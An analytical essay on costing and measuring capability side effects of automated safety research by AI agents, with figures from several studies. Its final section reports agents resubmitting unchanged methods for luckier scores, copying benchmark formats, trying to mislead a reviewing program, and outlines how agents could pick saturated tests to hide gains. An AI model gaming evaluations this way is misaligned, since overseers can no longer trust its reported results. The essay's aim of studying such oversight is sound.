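The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a safety benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which 28 human researchers proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

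An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960, or about $6 for each scored method, plus the cost of the chips. In an earlier project, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour including model training.

### A check that looks only for losses

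Chen and colleagues did check for capability changes, but only for losses. They gave each trained model 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 instruction-following prompts from IFEval. They disqualified a method if the 95% interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. A method that raised all three scores by 20 points would have passed this check.

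The check also could not detect fairly large losses. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, each interval extends six points either way, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when accuracy falls by 12 points. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

Their results suggest an alignment tax on following instructions. MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten reported methods and GSM8K scores for seven, but IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If the methods had no effect on IFEval, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because several methods started from the same model. Comparing the answers question by question would have made the test more sensitive. A 12-point fall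 on 200 prompts would then be significant even if 40% of the results had changed. Anthropic's claim in its summary of the study that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong.

It is unclear whether any method raised capabilities, because the study wasn't designed to test this. If a method changed 10% of the answers on the 300 MMLU questions, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points, so the check could easily miss a two-point gain. Large gains seem unlikely, since the agents couldn't copy from a stronger model and 63% of the methods included something to keep the model close to its original state.

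Some of the safety benchmarks may have rewarded capability gains. The hallucination benchmarks, for instance, test whether a model sticks to what a source supports, which probably depends partly on reading comprehension. An agent whose method improved reading comprehension would then score better on safety, and the method would pass the capability check. Looking up each benchmark's capabilities correlation would have been an easy way to spot this risk, although the correlation depends on which models are used to calculate it.

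Such side effects would matter more in a leading model, and automated research has already been applied to one. In a follow-up, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing over 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained with the best method scored 65% on an automated safety audit, against 72% for the released model. Methods were rejected if they made the model refuse harmless requests or recognise tests more often. These checks are useful, but they don't measure an externality either.

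### Time and cost of each measure

A run that produces about 150 scored methods in 48 hours averages about three an hour, so ten parallel runs would produce about 30 an hour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated researchers may create more experiments, code and decisions than people can review, while companies employ fewer people to review them.

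The best evidence on how fast people can judge such work comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten safety researchers rated research proposals written by a model. They spent about six minutes per proposal on their own and another four discussing it with a colleague. At that speed, keeping up with 30 findings an hour would take five people working day and night. At $150 an hour, each reader would cost $25 per finding, about four times what the agents spent producing it.

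The table compares this with the other measures. The testing costs are rough estimates that assume a small model answers 700 questions in five minutes on an H200 rented for $3 an hour. Chen and colleagues say only that their 700 questions take "minutes".

| Measure | What it scores | Time per finding | Cost per finding | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities correlation | How closely a benchmark follows capability across models | Seconds, after the first calculation | Almost nothing | The effect of a particular method |
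| Before-and-after test, 700 questions | Change in one model's scores | 5 minutes | Under $1 | Small changes, larger models, reusable ideas |
| Before-and-after test, 7,800 questions | The same, down to about one point | 1 hour | $3 | Larger models, reusable ideas |
| The same, with three treated and three control models | The effect of the safety idea apart from extra training | 9 hours on one chip | $26 | Larger models, reusable ideas |
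| A model reading the report | Whatever the prompt asks for | Seconds to minutes | Probably cents | Unknown, since nobody has tested it |
| An expert reading the report | The expert's guess at the effect | 10 minutes | $25 | Experts often disagree |
| Citations | Who used the idea | Years | Little | What people would have done without it |

For small models, the before-and-after test is fast and affordable enough to run on every scored method. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study needed about 1.6 hours for each scored method, so a second chip could spend an hour testing each one without falling behind. The larger test would add roughly $3 to the cost of a method, which was already more than $6.

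Testing leading models would cost more. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, 7,800 answers come to 78 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, one round of testing costs $780. Testing 1,000 findings, with one round for each, would cost $780,000, excluding the cost of training controls.

### Shorter tests and smaller models

Asking fewer questions would cut the cost. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks, using the formula from educational testing that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also used. If *a* is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones and *P* is the chance of a safe answer, the question provides

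information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

A question with *a* = 2 provides one unit of information about a model that answers it safely half the time, but only 0.19 units about a model that answers it safely 95% of the time. After each answer, the procedure updates its estimate of the model's safety and selects the question that would now provide the most information, much as some computerised school exams do.

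This cut the number of questions by at least 80% on every benchmark where the short test could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full one. The reduction reached 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024, from 5,694 questions to about six. Using the same short list of questions for every model cut the number by between 80% and 99.8%.

But Spagliardi and colleagues wanted to rank different models, which is much easier than detecting a small change in one model. Suppose models' scores on the full benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points. A short test whose scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with full scores then predicts a model's full score with a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 4.4 points. That error is small enough to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, but too large to detect a one-point externality.

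Choosing better questions would still help. For a small change *δ* in ability, and treating the answers before and after training as independent, a test needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (information per question × *δ*²)

questions to detect the change in 80% of experiments. With ordinary questions (*a* = 1, *P* = 0.8), each provides 0.16 units, a one-point gain is a change of 0.0625 in ability, and the test needs about 25,000 questions. With questions that provide one unit each, it needs about 4,000. That is a saving of 84%, but few benchmarks contain 4,000 questions of that quality.

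The formula also assumes that one underlying ability explains all the answers. A safety method that improved only coding would break that assumption, and a short test chosen from older models' answers might contain no coding questions.

Testing small models instead of large ones is the other way to save money, but the evidence for it covers only safety gains. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents trained. Nobody seems to have checked whether capability side effects also carry over. They may not, because a technique that improves planning on long tasks may do nothing for a two-billion-parameter model that can't plan such tasks at all. Finding no capability gain in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a leading model would show none.

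### How well models judge research

A language model can read a report in seconds. The 2026 project that identified 2,328 safety papers at three machine learning conferences used a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

The project shows that reading at this scale is practical, but not that it is accurate. Its creators published their instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, but their write-up gives no error rate against human labels. They also consider the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes fuzzy.

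Even perfect labels would describe a paper's topic, not its effect. Each paper gets a single class, so a safety paper that also advances capabilities counts only as safety. Anthropic's work on induction heads would probably go under interpretability, with nothing to connect it to H3. Flagging whole topics wouldn't help much either. Flagging interpretability and alignment training, which includes work like RLHF, would send 1,114 of the 2,328 safety papers for closer review.

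TASTE is a harder test of judgement. A model sees two research proposals and must pick the one an experienced safety researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

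Some of the errors would also affect a screen for externalities. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often learned crude shortcuts, such as relying on which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model shown past cases of spillover might similarly learn to flag everything about interpretability.

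General ability does not guarantee good judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Neither the classification project nor TASTE tested whether models can score externalities, which may be easier than judging a proposal's overall merit. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Predicting whether a safety method will raise a mathematics score is a similar task. Predicting who else might use the idea is probably closer to the judgements in TASTE, where a main cause of disagreement was that researchers had different expectations about things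 like how well a technique would generalise.

Testing a screen properly would require many findings with known effects. If a screen catches 90% of important findings, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 35 important findings. If 2% of findings are important, finding that many would mean sorting about 1,750 findings by a more reliable method, which for spillover could mean waiting years.

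### Sorting 1,000 findings

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 automated findings matter for capabilities. A screen that classifies 90% of each group correctly catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. It sends 116 findings for closer review and misses two. A screen that classifies 60% of each group correctly catches 12 and wrongly flags 392. It sends 404 findings for review and misses eight. Picking 404 findings at random would catch about eight, only four fewer than the weaker screen.

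At ten minutes and $25 per finding, one expert could read the 116 in about 19 hours for $2,900. The 404 would take 67 hours and cost $10,100. Reading all 1,000 would be expensive, at 167 hours and $25,000, but would give every finding a human reader.

A score of 60% on pairs, as in TASTE, is worse than being right about 60% of each group. Accuracy on pairs is the same quantity as the AUROC used for anomaly detectors, that is, the chance that a randomly chosen important finding scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it is possible to convert one kind of accuracy into the other:

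accuracy on each group = Φ(Φ⁻¹(accuracy on pairs) / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table applies this to the 1,000 findings. The last column shows how many a screen would have to flag if its users lowered the threshold until it caught 18 of the 20.

| Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on each group | Flagged | Missed | Flagged to catch 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
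| 60% (best model on TASTE) | 57% | 432 | 9 | 824 |
| 77% (experts on TASTE) | 70% | 309 | 6 | 600 |
| 96.5% | 90% | 116 | 2 | 116 |

A screen that spotted externalities as accurately as the experts predicted each other's preferences would therefore have to flag 600 findings to catch 18. Real findings could be harder to sort, because the pairs in TASTE were unusually clear-cut. The 90% screen needs a much higher accuracy on pairs than either models or people reached in TASTE.

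A before-and-after test would do better on findings that directly raise a model's scores. Suppose ten of the 20 important findings do this, and the other ten contain ideas that someone else could use. A test that detects 80% of real gains, with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag about 58 findings, including eight or nine of the 20. Closer review would take much less work than with the 60% screen, but the test would miss nearly all the findings with useful ideas.

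Running several screens only helps if they make different mistakes. If two model readers are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, flagging every finding that either one objects to would select about 206 findings and miss almost none of the 20. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of compelling research that contains systematic errors neither people nor agents notice. A screen built from the same kind of model as the automated researchers could well miss the same errors they do.

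The findings are not independent either, which could save work. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Reviewers could study each family of methods closely once and then look only at the variations. But a wrong judgement about a family would then be repeated for a hundred findings at a time.

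A reviewer could also save time by screening only the ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But the agents ranked methods by safety, and a method that did little for safety might still improve capabilities. The discarded methods would need screening too if other people could read them.

### Gaming the score

The discussion so far assumes that agents don't try to influence the score. If their reward depended on a low measured externality, the easiest way to get one would be to choose tests on which scores hardly change. Suppose a method makes a model much better at reasoning. On a benchmark where the model already scores 99%, the gain can't exceed one percentage point, and on one where it scores zero because every problem is far too hard, there may be no gain. An agent could report both results truthfully, and a model reading the report would see two capability tests with little or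 no change.

Repeating a noisy test can also hide a capability gain. If each measurement has a standard error of one point, the lowest of ten will on average be about 1.5 points below the true value, so a real gain of 1.5 points will look like zero. Agents in Chen and colleagues' study did something similar with their safety scores. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those 39 an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

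In ten cases agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Some did more than one of these. One agent copied the style of IFEval, a capability test, and planned to describe its data as generic. Agents in that study had a reason to make capability look higher, since a large loss meant disqualification, whereas a penalty for externalities would give them a reason to make it look lower.

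Few of these attempts succeeded. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the attempts that used a copied format or misleading description did. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, though, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A score can also become unreliable without any cheating. When agents tried to improve resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model processes) on a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it had not been optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Similarly, agents that kept adjusting a method until one capability test stayed flat might find a method that keeps only that test flat, while the model improves elsewhere.

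Using several tests that the agents can't see or choose would reduce both problems. Chen and colleagues did this for safety, with several benchmarks, hidden questions and a separate evaluator. An externality test could also require evidence that any gain is below a fixed limit, so that a small or noisy test no longer helps an agent pass.

However, agents would probably still push their methods up to the limit. This happened with a check on needless refusals in a larger experiment, where agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. On a scale where higher means more refusals, a submission failed if the lower end of its 95% interval was above 1.024. Among the submissions that passed, the one with the best safety score had an interval starting at 1.024, and every submission with a better safety score failed. With a limit of one point on capability gains, the best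 safety methods might each raise capabilities by just under a point. If a developer combined ten of them and their effects added up, the model would gain almost ten points, even though every method had passed.
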